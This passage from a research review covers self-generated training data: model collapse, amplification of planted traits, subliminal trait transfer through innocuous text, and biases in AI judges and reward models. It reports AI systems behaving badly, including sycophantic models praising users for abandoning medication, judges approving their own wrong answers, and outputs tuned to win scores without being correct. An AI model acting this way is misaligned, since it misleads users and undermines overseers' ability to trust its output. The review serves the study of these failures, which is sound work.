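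This self-checking reward raised accuracy well beyond what rewarding confidence achieved, and accuracy did not collapse during the run. Around step 200 the rewards became less accurate because the model had begun producing wrong answers that passed its own check. The rewards then recovered, and the share of correct solutions rose throughout. The quality of the checker mattered. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two checklists, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

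These results support the earlier argument that self-judgement works when a model can verify answers better than it can generate them. A model can check a Countdown answer with a short calculation that is separate from the search for the answer, but it has no such calculation for checking whether Sydney is the capital of Australia.

Training can be unstable even when the rewards are correct. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes experiments by Lin in which a language model learned to write code and was rewarded only for correct code. Within a single run, the share of tasks it solved at the first attempt rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. Two kinds of penalty for moving away from the earlier model did not prevent this. A collapse alone is therefore weak evidence that labels were wrong. The masking experiment included a direct comparison, so it is stronger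 evidence than the many runs in which scores only rose and fell.

### From mathematics to open-ended answers

The thresholds from these mathematics runs are unlikely to apply to chat assistants, partly because the labels change at different rates. In the voting runs, the model voted afresh at every step, about 1,000 times in the longest run. Yuan and colleagues had their model score new answers only twice. The model's steady improvement over those two rounds doesn't rule out a later decline, and the researchers called their results preliminary.

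Written judgements may also strengthen a false belief more slowly than votes do. If every sampled answer names Sydney as Australia's capital, the chosen and rejected answers contain the same mistake, so DPO should do little to make it more or less likely. When the answers name different cities, the score also depends on clarity, length and thoroughness. If those qualities outweigh the city's name, the preference between answers is close to random with respect to the fact, and the error mostly persists. A judge that penalises Canberra as a mistake would strengthen the error much faster. This is an inference from how the labels are produced, since none of these experiments tracked a particular false belief through rounds of written judgement.

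Open-ended answers also give a model more ways to score well without being right. One is to write longer answers, which both written judgements and implicit rewards encouraged. In mathematics, checking against an answer key exposes such failures quickly. Developers usually have another model score advice or essays, and that model may reward the same qualities.

It is unclear whether larger models are less likely to amplify their own errors. Self-rewarding worked with 70 billion parameters and did poorly with about 7 billion, which suggests that a model needs a certain level of ability to judge answers. But those experiments also differed in their prompts, scoring method and tests. Among the small models that He and colleagues trained on votes, the larger ones collapsed sooner. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters. Today's leading models judge answers far better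 than any of these, so they should produce fewer wrong labels. Their remaining errors may be harder to find, because a stronger model's mistakes are more likely to be consistent.

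## Experiments that retrain models on their own output over many rounds

A model's answers can shape its successors even if nobody scores them, because each new model learns from text that the last one wrote. Researchers have repeated this cycle for up to 20 rounds to see which traits grow and which fade. Plain imitation usually preserves or weakens a trait that researchers planted. Traits grow more reliably when some step in the cycle keeps favouring them, but political biases from a model's original training have also grown without an obvious step of that kind.

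### Model collapse and the replies to it

The best-known experiment appeared in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, July 2024). Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small Meta language model, on real text, then trained each new version on text generated by the previous one. Over the generations, most of the generated text became more predictable, while a small but growing part became very strange. The researchers called this model collapse.

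In model collapse, rare content disappears through sampling. If one sentence in a thousand mentions a fact, a sample of 1,000 sentences misses it 37% of the time, and a model that learns only from that sample cannot recover it. Sampling can also make a frequent error permanent, but on average it neither raises nor lowers the error's share. Suppose a model names Sydney as Australia's capital 62.5% of the time and Canberra the rest. It writes 32 answers, its successor copies their proportions exactly, and the process repeats. The share of Sydney rises in some rounds and falls in others. After a few dozen rounds, most runs reach either all Sydney or all Canberra, and 62.5% of runs eventually end at Sydney. Training on majority-vote rewards, by contrast, pushes the model towards the leading answer in nearly every round.

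Most replies to the *Nature* study concern what happens to the real data. In the harshest design, each round's text replaces all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) instead kept the original data and added each round's text to it, which prevented collapse. *Collapse or Thrive* compared three ways of using real and synthetic data in two statistical problems and language-model fine-tuning, and confirmed that developers can contain collapse. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that errors grow exponentially over the rounds unless there is enough real data or some other safeguard.

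In May 2026, news reports such as Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* said that a single human-made data point could prevent collapse. They were based on *Lost in Retraining* (2025), by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, which later appeared in *Physical Review Letters*. The paper analyses exponential families, a class of probability distributions that includes the bell curve, each described by a limited set of parameters. A common way to fit such a distribution is to pick the parameters that make the data most probable. Repeating this step always ends in collapse if each fit uses only samples from the previous one. For example, refitting a bell curve to ten of its own samples shrinks its variance by an average of 10% per round.

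Foffano's article for the International Centre for Theoretical Physics, also titled *Lost in Retraining*, describes two remedies that follow from the result. One is to include a new data point from outside the loop. The other is to fit the parameters with a prior or a penalty that stops them from growing without limit. Foffano notes that realistic neural networks differ from the distributions the theorem covers, so developers can't use it to decide how much real text to keep. The theorem also concerns the variety of a model's output rather than its truth, so a model that writes varied text about Sydney as Australia's capital would not count as collapsed.

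### Seven planted traits

Roe and colleagues tested whether particular traits grow stronger over repeated retraining. They planted seven: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), misanthropy, a tendency to give harmful advice ("misalignment") and pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. To plant a trait, they fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples, sometimes fewer than 20. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the model's answers to 12 questions for the strength of the trait, from 1 to 100, and separately for coherence.

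A run counted as amplification if, in any round from the fourth onwards, the trait score was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait. This threshold excludes most of the noise in the judge's scores, but also smaller rises. A run cannot meet it if the first model with the trait scores above 85.

In the first set of experiments, each model answered everyday questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, and its answers became the SFT data for the next. Every round restarted from the original model, so the trait could pass only through the text. Amplification was rare and depended on tiny changes in the setup. The lucky trait grew with 24 examples to plant it and 30 or 40 answers per round, but with 26 examples it nearly disappeared by the sixth round. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss stayed roughly constant, and with enough planting examples it lasted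 for at least 20 rounds without growing.

Chance may explain much of this sensitivity. Suppose a trait appears in half of a model's texts and each new model reproduces the share in its training texts. After six rounds of 30 texts each, the share will typically have moved about 21 percentage points from its starting value, enough to cross a 15-point threshold. With 1,000 texts per round, it will typically have moved about 4 points. Sampling alone would produce as many rises as falls, but falls were more common in the experiments, so imitation probably also loses part of the trait each time.

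Roe and colleagues repeated some of these runs with new random seeds. Amplification appeared in 43 of 170 runs when they reused the model with the planted trait, but in only 1 of 170 when they also planted the trait afresh. Amplification is less fragile than the second figure suggests, because planting was itself unreliable. For hopelessness, going from 14 examples to 18 took the trait from barely present to dominant. Many of the new models therefore never acquired a trait to amplify.

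The second set of experiments used free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate model-written web pages entering pretraining data. Roe and colleagues tested three traits in four models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Each model received a neutral opening, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition, and wrote a document from it. Amplification occurred in 12 of 270 runs: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. In the clearest cases, it occurred with 30 documents per round and disappeared with 50.

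The Nvidia trait is the closest of the seven to a factual belief, but the judge scored general caution rather than the belief itself. Roe and colleagues considered the specific belief too narrow to survive many rounds. The experiments therefore give little direct evidence about whether a false belief would strengthen or fade.

### Preferring the newest model's answers

The third set used DPO on a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In the first round, the chosen answers were 100 examples of the trait. In each later round, the newest model wrote the chosen answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones, with no judge to compare them. Training continued from the newest model, which also served as DPO's reference model.

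Under this procedure, the lucky and bliss traits grew over successive rounds, in some runs nearly to the maximum score. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment barely at all. The growth occurred across a wide range of settings, including when the rejected answers came from the model two versions back instead of the original. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stayed level. Only one configuration with restarts showed some growth, which stopped after the second round. It used 600 pairs per round and a learning rate that never fell.

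| Training | Each round restarts from the original model | Each round continues from the last model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | Rare, fragile growth | Similar to restarting, tested on hopelessness |
| Training on documents | Growth in 12 of 270 runs | No growth, in a smaller test |
| DPO preferring the newest model | Mostly no growth | Strong growth for lucky and bliss, less for misanthropy, very little for misalignment |

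Steady growth therefore required both continuing from the last model and a preference for newer answers. The preference trained the model to move further from the original, whereas SFT only trained it to copy.

The formula that Pan and colleagues derived for DPO suggests why restarting helped. Suppose a trait appears in 10% of the original model's answers and 20% of the newest model's. With β at 0.1, DPO would raise it to 99.7% in a single round if training converged, even starting from a fresh copy of the original. No such jump occurred, presumably because each round was very short, usually a single pass through at most 160 pairs. A restarted model can move only as far as one short round takes it, while a continued model adds each round's movement to the last. If this explanation is right, restarting works by limiting the total amount of training, and much longer rounds could weaken the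 protection. Raising the learning rate did not show this, since the restarted models mostly became incoherent before the trait grew.

Always treating the newer model's answer as the preferred one is a strong assumption, because it implies that users like whatever the latest version writes, however extreme it becomes. Roe and colleagues call their set-up stylised and acknowledge that users may stop preferring a trait once it goes too far. For example, someone who asks for help with a job application will probably tire of an assistant that keeps pointing out good omens.

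The rule also makes each round push further in the same direction as the last, whether that makes the model better or worse. If the first round happened to make a model name Canberra more often, later rounds would correct the error. The experiment shows how quickly a consistent preference can compound, but not how often real users or model judges have such a preference.

### Whether amplification breaks the model

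Amplifying a trait often damaged the text. In one SFT run, the luckiness score came close to its maximum, but the answers were mostly strings of lucky emojis. Models with amplified hopelessness kept repeating the same apology. Under DPO, coherence scores fell less, though sentences became much shorter. Roe and colleagues describe this loss of coherence as a natural shield, because extreme amplification makes a model obviously worse.

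Their own sycophancy results show that this protection is incomplete. The amplified models remained fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found another kind of harm that can precede visible damage. It measured an equal-opportunity gap between men and women when models predicted people's professions from biographies. The gap stayed at roughly 11 to 13 over repeated training on human text but reached 14 to 20 with synthetic text, and it generally widened before scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell significantly.

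A factual error may need even less damage to grow, since a model can name Sydney every time without writing one awkward sentence.

### Political bias and simulated users

Political bias has grown under SFT even in experiments that did not plant such a trait. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote 1,518 articles, which became the training data for the next generation, and so on for ten generations. A separate classifier judged each article's political leaning.

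The share of right-leaning articles rose from 53.7% for the model trained on real news to a peak of 67.6% in the sixth generation. Centrist articles stayed at about a third, so the increase came from a drop in left-leaning ones. By the tenth generation, the text had become largely incoherent, which makes the later measurements hard to interpret because the classifier was trained on real articles, not repetitive fragments.

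Keeping 10% of the real articles in every round prevented the collapse and brought the right-leaning share down to 41.9% by the tenth generation. In another experiment, Wang, Wu and colleagues started from only centrist articles. Keeping 10% of the real data again prevented collapse, but the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. They conclude that avoiding collapse does not necessarily prevent bias. That is true, but real data protect against a particular error only if they are inconsistent with it. The real articles in this experiment were all centrist, so keeping them pushed the model in the same direction as the bias.

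They also argue that different neurons drive the two problems. Out of 9,216 neurons, the weights of 3,243 were correlated with changes in bias and those of 1,033 with changes in text quality, and 389 neurons were in both groups. Two unrelated sets of these sizes would share about 363 neurons by chance, so the overlap is consistent with two unrelated processes but does not show that separate groups of neurons are responsible.

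*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) added a form of user feedback in which people who get poor service may leave, so later training data will contain fewer of their requests. For news articles, the researchers treated left-leaning text as the neglected group and cut its share of the prompts from 40% to 22% over three rounds. The cuts followed a fixed schedule that did not depend on the model's performance, and no real users took part.

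The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave a right-leaning continuation to a balanced set of 1,000 articles. In the real-data comparison, the share of left-leaning articles fell in the same way, but people wrote all the text.

| Training procedure | Start | After three rounds on real text | After three rounds on model-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the last model | 55.9% | 59.8% | 71.4% |
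| Restart from the base model | 55.9% | 60.9% | 64.9% |

Restarting training reduced the growth but did not stop it. Model-written text ended 4 points above real text when training restarted, compared with about 12 points when training continued. Most of the growth seems to have come from retraining itself, not from the simulated departures from the left-leaning group. In tests with Llama 2 7B, the right-leaning share rose from 58.0% to 70.6% in an ordinary loop that reused the same prompts, and to 74.0% when the left-leaning group shrank.

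In a preliminary test, Wang, Cai and colleagues replaced SFT with DPO and built the pairs by scoring text quality without regard to politics. Bias fell from 63.1% to 61.3% when training continued from the last model and to 62.5% when training restarted, and text quality improved. Continued DPO therefore amplifies only the traits that are more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones.

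In the mathematics experiment, the difference in accuracy between easy and hard problems shrank over the rounds while overall accuracy fell. A shrinking bias of this kind can therefore accompany a decline in the model's performance, and is not by itself evidence of progress towards equal performance.

### When better answers carry a bias

A judge that ranks answers only by quality can still amplify a bias if the model's better answers happen to contain it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) constructed such a case in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer prompts containing the phrase "can you" with either a helpful answer that used the word "AI" or a poor answer that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each prompt by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a preference pair.

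Only the chosen answer contained the keyword in 41.2% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time, so it did not favor the word itself. After training by reinforcement learning or DPO, the share of answers with the keyword still rose from 19.4% to nearly 100%. To test the cause, the researchers made the biased and unbiased answers equally good, and selecting the best of several answers then no longer increased the bias.

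Five rounds of reinforcement learning followed. After each round, the best model answered 2,560 new prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked the answers, and the rankings were added to the existing preference data. A new reward model was trained on the combined data, and reinforcement learning restarted from the initial model. The bias quickly approached 100% in the first three rounds, then grew more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth.

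The bias eventually weakened because it had become so common. Once nearly every answer contained the keyword, both answers in a new pair usually had it, so the pair gave no reason to prefer it. These pairs gradually diluted the earlier ones. Quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round, since the model had learned to write its better answers with the keyword. Hahm and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tried reward models designed to resist misleading patterns.

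Each of these rounds restarted from the initial model, but the bias was still strongly amplified in the first three because the preference data and the reward model carried it from one round to the next.

The same mechanism could apply to a false belief, for example if a full paragraph calling Sydney the capital of Australia scores higher than the one-word answer "Canberra". Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such links between quality and bias arise in ordinary training. The spread of creature words in OpenAI's GPT-5 models is relevant to that question. In their own tests, the bias grew about as much as with the original data even when only 5% of the preference pairs linked the keyword to quality and the rest came from an ordinary dataset.

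### Why the results differ

These studies seem to disagree about whether imitation alone can amplify a trait and whether restarting prevents it, partly because they differ in what they count as amplification. The right-leaning share in GPT-2 rose by 13.9 points, just below the 15 points that Roe and colleagues required to call a change amplification, and the restarted Llama 3.1 rose by 9.0. A share of articles and a judge's average score are different scales, but Roe and colleagues would probably have reported more amplification with a lower threshold.

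Another difference is that Wang, Wu and colleagues had GPT-2 write its training articles by always choosing the most likely next token, which is in effect a selection step. If the model slightly favoured a right-leaning phrase over the alternative, that phrase appeared every time. This is a form of sharpening, much like taking a majority vote on each token. Sharpening can't be the full explanation, though, because Wang, Cai and colleagues drew random samples for their training data and still saw the bias grow.

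The origin of the trait may matter more. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-2 wrote right-leaning articles 46.8% of the time and left-leaning ones about 5%. Roe and colleagues, by contrast, planted traits that their models had mostly lacked. Restarting from the original model counteracts a planted trait, but it brings back any bias the original model had. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue on theoretical grounds in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* that repeated learning strengthens the biases a model begins with.

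This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies compared a planted version of a trait with an original version of the same trait. If the explanation is right, the rarity of amplification under SFT is less reassuring for factual errors, because models usually learn their misconceptions in pretraining.

The amount of training data affects random variation in the results more than the direction of change. The political experiments used 1,518 articles or 5,000 examples per round and made five passes through them, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the steady growth they found. In the smallest runs by Roe and colleagues, which used 30 or 40 texts, a rise or fall could easily be due to chance. Developers who train on large datasets should see fewer such chance changes.

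### Traits in text that never mentions them

Deleting every text that states an error may not stop a model from learning it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every reply that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same base model without the instruction, on the remaining replies. The student became more likely to name that animal as its favourite.

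The trait also passed through code and written reasoning, according to *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026). *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found the same effect in faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Paraphrases of unrelated sentences raised a student model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points, and paraphrases of sentences that contradicted the preference raised it by 18.1.

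Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student sharing a base model. The instruction to love cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. The student learns to match those numbers, and because its internal connections are the same as the teacher's, the adjustment that matches them can also make it favour cats. Much of the signal lies in the few places where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes in its account of earlier work that leaving these places out of training mostly removes the effect.

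Later experiments show that a shared base model makes transfer much stronger but is not always necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared many pairs of small models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in different orders, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested larger models and found no transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen, two separately developed model families.

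The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with the same standing instructions as in training, but in 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues found transfer after training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA is not essential, but developers can't assume the effect will be equally strong in every pipeline.

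Self-generated data automatically meet the shared-base condition, because the teacher and the student are versions of the same model. Filters that check one text at a time may also miss the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's number sequences with random ones that matched only how often each number appeared. No single sequence contained the trait, but training on them still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models.

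These results do not imply that the trait becomes stronger than it was in the teacher. The risk is greatest when a developer restarts from an older model to remove an error, then trains it on filtered text from the newer model. The error could return even though the text never states it. The experiments mostly used preferences for animals, so they do not show whether a specific false belief would pass between models in the same way. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model wrote the text and testing that model directly for the unwanted trait, since neither check depends on the text's content.

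## Audits of preference labels made by language models

A model can get worse in training for many reasons, so researchers also study preference labels separately from training. In an audit, a language model called the judge picks the better answer in each pair, and researchers check its picks against evidence that it did not supply. The judge may write out a verdict or, like a reward model, give each answer a number.

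### Two ways to check a label

A direct audit compares a model judge's labels with known answers or experts' choices. This gives an error rate, but the standard of comparison can be weak. In the earlier audit of open-book answers, for instance, people also judged usefulness and thoroughness, so the model's labels could match theirs without being right about the facts.

Another method is to change one feature of an answer and check whether the label flips. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model add a feature to answers by rewriting them, for example by turning a sentence about the health benefits of exercise into a numbered list. Because any rewriting alters the wording a little, they had the model rewrite the result again to remove the feature, then compared the two rewrites. A judge that picks the list much more than half the time is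 responding to the format. Whether that is a mistake depends on what readers want, so three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

The two methods find different faults. Checking labels against known answers would show that a judge accepts Sydney as Australia's capital, while changing only the length of an answer would show that the judge favours long answers, whichever city they name. Both methods test only the facts or features that the auditor chooses, so other errors can remain in the labels.

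### Self-preference and real quality

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of how models rate their own work. Six models did tasks that included translation, then criticised and revised their own output for up to ten rounds. A model kept a revision only if it scored the new version higher than the old one. The paper defines self-bias as the average difference between a model's score for its own text and the true score. A second statistic measures whether the differences are skewed in one direction.

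Translation scores ranged from −25 to 0, where 0 meant a perfect sentence. A graduate student graded 50 translations from Yoruba at the start and after ten rounds. Compared with those grades, GPT-4 overrated its first translations by 8.1 points and its final ones by 14.6. Gemini's overrating rose from 9.6 to 17.6 points and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9, while the translations did not measurably improve.

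In an experiment by Xu, Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4 translated a sentence quoting a scientist whose diabetic mice no longer had diabetes. The translation said that four rats without diabetes had developed it. GPT-4 revised it twice, changing "At this point" to "Presently" and "he added" to "he elaborated", but kept the reversed meaning. Its own score for the translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at about −11. The experiment involved no training, but a developer who kept only the answers GPT-4 rated highest would have added this mistranslation to the training data. Larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced models' bias toward their own output.

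Their statistic cannot distinguish self-preference from a tendency to score all translations generously, because the models scored only their own. Having a model compare its own answers with another model's creates a different problem, since a strong model may usually pick its own answers because they are better.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured self-preference using only pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. Two reference judges, versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used a ten-point scale to score 20 models' answers to 100 questions. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. The researchers then measured how often each model picked its own answer from such a pair, and subtracted a baseline taken from pairs that contained none of its answers. More capable models often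 showed more self-preference, even when they could tell good answers from bad ones. Asking a judge to compare answers on one criterion at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

However, the pairs labeled equal are only roughly equal. The two reference judges differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the threshold. Three human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels 79.8% of the time on deliberately difficult cases. A strong model's answer could therefore be better in ways the reference judges missed, and a justified preference for it would then count as bias.

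Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested whether models prefer their own choices when there is no written story to judge. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, and repeated the task 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them. Seven rated their own selections higher on average, Kimi K2.6 by 1.09 points and GPT-5.5 by 0.86. But most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same rating. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, indistinguishable from zero.

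The judges were then told, truthfully or falsely, whose work each selection was. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 4.9 on average and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. In training, such a label would raise the scores of all of a model's answers together, so it should not change which of them wins a comparison. It could matter if a developer kept every answer above a fixed score.

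This experiment shows that apparent self-preference can come from differences in quality. Chae, Kim and colleagues also cite work by Roytburg and colleagues that traces almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. The experiment can't rule out a preference for familiar wording, because the selections contained none of the models' own wording. The selections also couldn't be factually wrong.

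*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined factual errors. Six small models answered questions about medical images and then judged, in a fresh conversation, whether an answer was correct. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. To test whether authorship mattered, the researchers collected wrong answers from all six models, hid their origin and had every model judge all of them. They accounted for differences in how readily each model accepts answers and how believable each model's errors are.

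All six models still accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of the other models, with odds of acceptance between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. At these ratios, a model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own. The comparison covers only wrong answers, so it does not show whether the preference is weaker for correct ones.

A model can approve its own wrong answer without favouring its own work, because it already finds the answer plausible and will often misread the image the same way when it checks. Jin and colleagues tested this by having models answer again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, and 79.0% of the time the models made the same or a compatible error. After five rounds of revision guided by a model's verdicts, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers on each dataset were still wrong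 but had been accepted, and at most 5.9% had been corrected.

For self-generated training data, this shared error is a bigger concern than a model's bias toward its own style. A model that compares only its own answers, as in the self-rewarding loop, has no other model's answers to underrate, but it can still accept its own mistakes. The shared error is also harder to remove, since hiding the author's name doesn't reduce it. A narrower check helped somewhat. Jin and colleagues had the model name the smallest visible difference between two candidate answers, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the correctly accepted ones.

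### When the judge also wrote the test

An audit needs pairs whose correct label the auditor knows. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) created such pairs by having a model write two conversations about the same document, one sound and one with a single deliberate flaw, such as an invented answer or a contradiction of something said earlier. A judge scored a point only if it picked the better conversation and identified the flaw's turn and type. They generated 1,200 pairs on machine learning, biomedicine and finance, kept 652 after several filters, and ranked 21 judges. They also checked a sample of 120 pairs by hand and found that 17 had wrong or ambiguous labels.

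GPT-5.5, which wrote and checked the pairs, ranked second as a judge. When the researchers regenerated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh place, while Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times.

Tang, Liu and colleagues call this a self-preferential bias. The term fits loosely, because the same model wrote both conversations in each pair, so GPT-5.5 never had to choose between its own writing and someone else's. More likely, a model recognises the flaws it would itself write under a given description and sorts them into the same categories. Whatever the cause, a model's score as a judge can depend heavily on whether it wrote the test. A developer who audits self-judged labels with examples from the same model will probably overestimate the labels' accuracy.

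A related problem is preference leakage, in which a judge favours models trained on data written by a model related to the judge, even when it is not judging its own text. If a small model learns from GPT-written answers and a GPT model then compares it with a rival, some of the small model's advantage may come from its GPT-like style. Yang, Hu and colleagues list leakage towards particular model families among the known faults of model judges.

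Reward models are measurably sensitive to the styles of particular language models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) calculated how typical each of 4,800 answers was of a particular language model, compared with a panel of other models, and correlated this with the scores from five reward models. The correlations, positive or negative, averaged only about 0.1 in size, but for some pairings of language model and reward model they were between 0.2 and 0.4. A model's style therefore accounted for roughly 1% of the differences in how answers ranked on average, and 4% to 16% in the stronger pairings.

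These results are a reason to use a judge from a different developer. The medical models accepted fewer of one another's errors than of their own, and outside feedback helped in the translation experiment. Changing the prompt may not work as well. Tang, Liu and colleagues tried four revised prompts for Opus 4.7, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and none made it as accurate as the older Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest switching judges instead of revising the prompt.

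Using a different model as the judge helps less when both models have learned the same falsehood. Developers train on much of the same public text, so a common misconception may well appear in all their models. The odds ratios from medical images describe errors that one small model is more likely to make than others are, and a second judge is best able to catch errors of this kind.

### Length, structure and confidence

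The audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues covered four reward models and three general-purpose judges. The models picked the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features tested, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. The reward models did worst on vagueness and needless jargon, where they disagreed with people more than half the time. They disagreed only about 15% of the time on lists, so people usually preferred the lists too.

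The researchers traced part of this to the data used to train the reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one of the two answers had a list, people had chosen the answer with the list 65.5% of the time. A reward model that learned this preference exactly would score that answer higher by log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64, by the same formula as for random label errors. If the two answers were otherwise equal, the model would rank the one with the list first every time. A tendency in human choices can thus become a fixed rule when a model applies it to new pairs. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

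Length bias has partly reversed since developers began to correct for it. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer of about 184 words and a right answer of either 171 or 477 words. An older reward model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the right answer was short, but often picked it when it was long. Several newer models, trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, were less likely to pick the right answer when it was long.

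A bias against expressions of doubt seems more directly harmful to accuracy. When Fein and colleagues placed "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one stated without doubt. Labels with this bias would favour "The capital of Australia is Sydney" over a hesitant "Canberra", and would train a model to omit justified expressions of doubt.

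Both groups found partial remedies. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature lost, which lowered the rate at which the models disagreed with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Fein and colleagues identified the direction in a reward model's internal activations that distinguishes, for example, hesitant answers from direct ones, and subtracted it. This reduced the length, confidence and answer-order biases, and average accuracy on a standard test fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method did not work for sycophancy, because removing the tendency to agree with users also removed some agreement with users who were right.

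### Where sycophancy comes from

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for sycophancy by adding a user's suggestion to questions that each model had answered correctly without one. When the suggestion was wrong, the models sided with it between 23.7% and 63.3% of the time. In the audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues, general-purpose judges picked the more sycophantic version of a response roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

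A common explanation for sycophantic assistants is that people like agreement and reward it in their preference labels. Two studies tested this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three datasets of human choices. It used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On 299 examples, this grader matched the majority of three human raters 92% of the time. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) instead tested three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at each stage of training.

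| | Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Yang, Zehr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 41,783 graded examples from three sets of human choices | Three sycophancy tests on saved versions of three models |
| Effect of preferences | The chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one somewhat more often than the reverse, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points | Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average in those four |
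| Other sources | Instructions to model judges, and user profiles placed in the prompt | Pretraining and SFT |
| Main gap | Trained no model on the human choices | Did not vary the preference data |

Both groups doubt that people's liking for flattery is the main cause of sycophancy, and both recommend better selection of training data. They differ on what else might cause it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues point to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), after which the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. On a test of whether models echo a user's opinions, SmolLM3's score rose from 71.4% to 91.8% during SFT and then stayed there. Averaged over all nine comparisons, preference training changed the scores by only about 0.3 points.

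Their evidence does not show that preference labels are harmless in general. A model that already echoes 92% of opinions has little room to get worse. Tülu 3's developers also had GPT-4o rate the answers, so the preference data did not come only from people. The largest rise after SFT, from 81.8% to 93.5% on the opinion test, occurred in OLMo 3 during a later stage of reinforcement learning.

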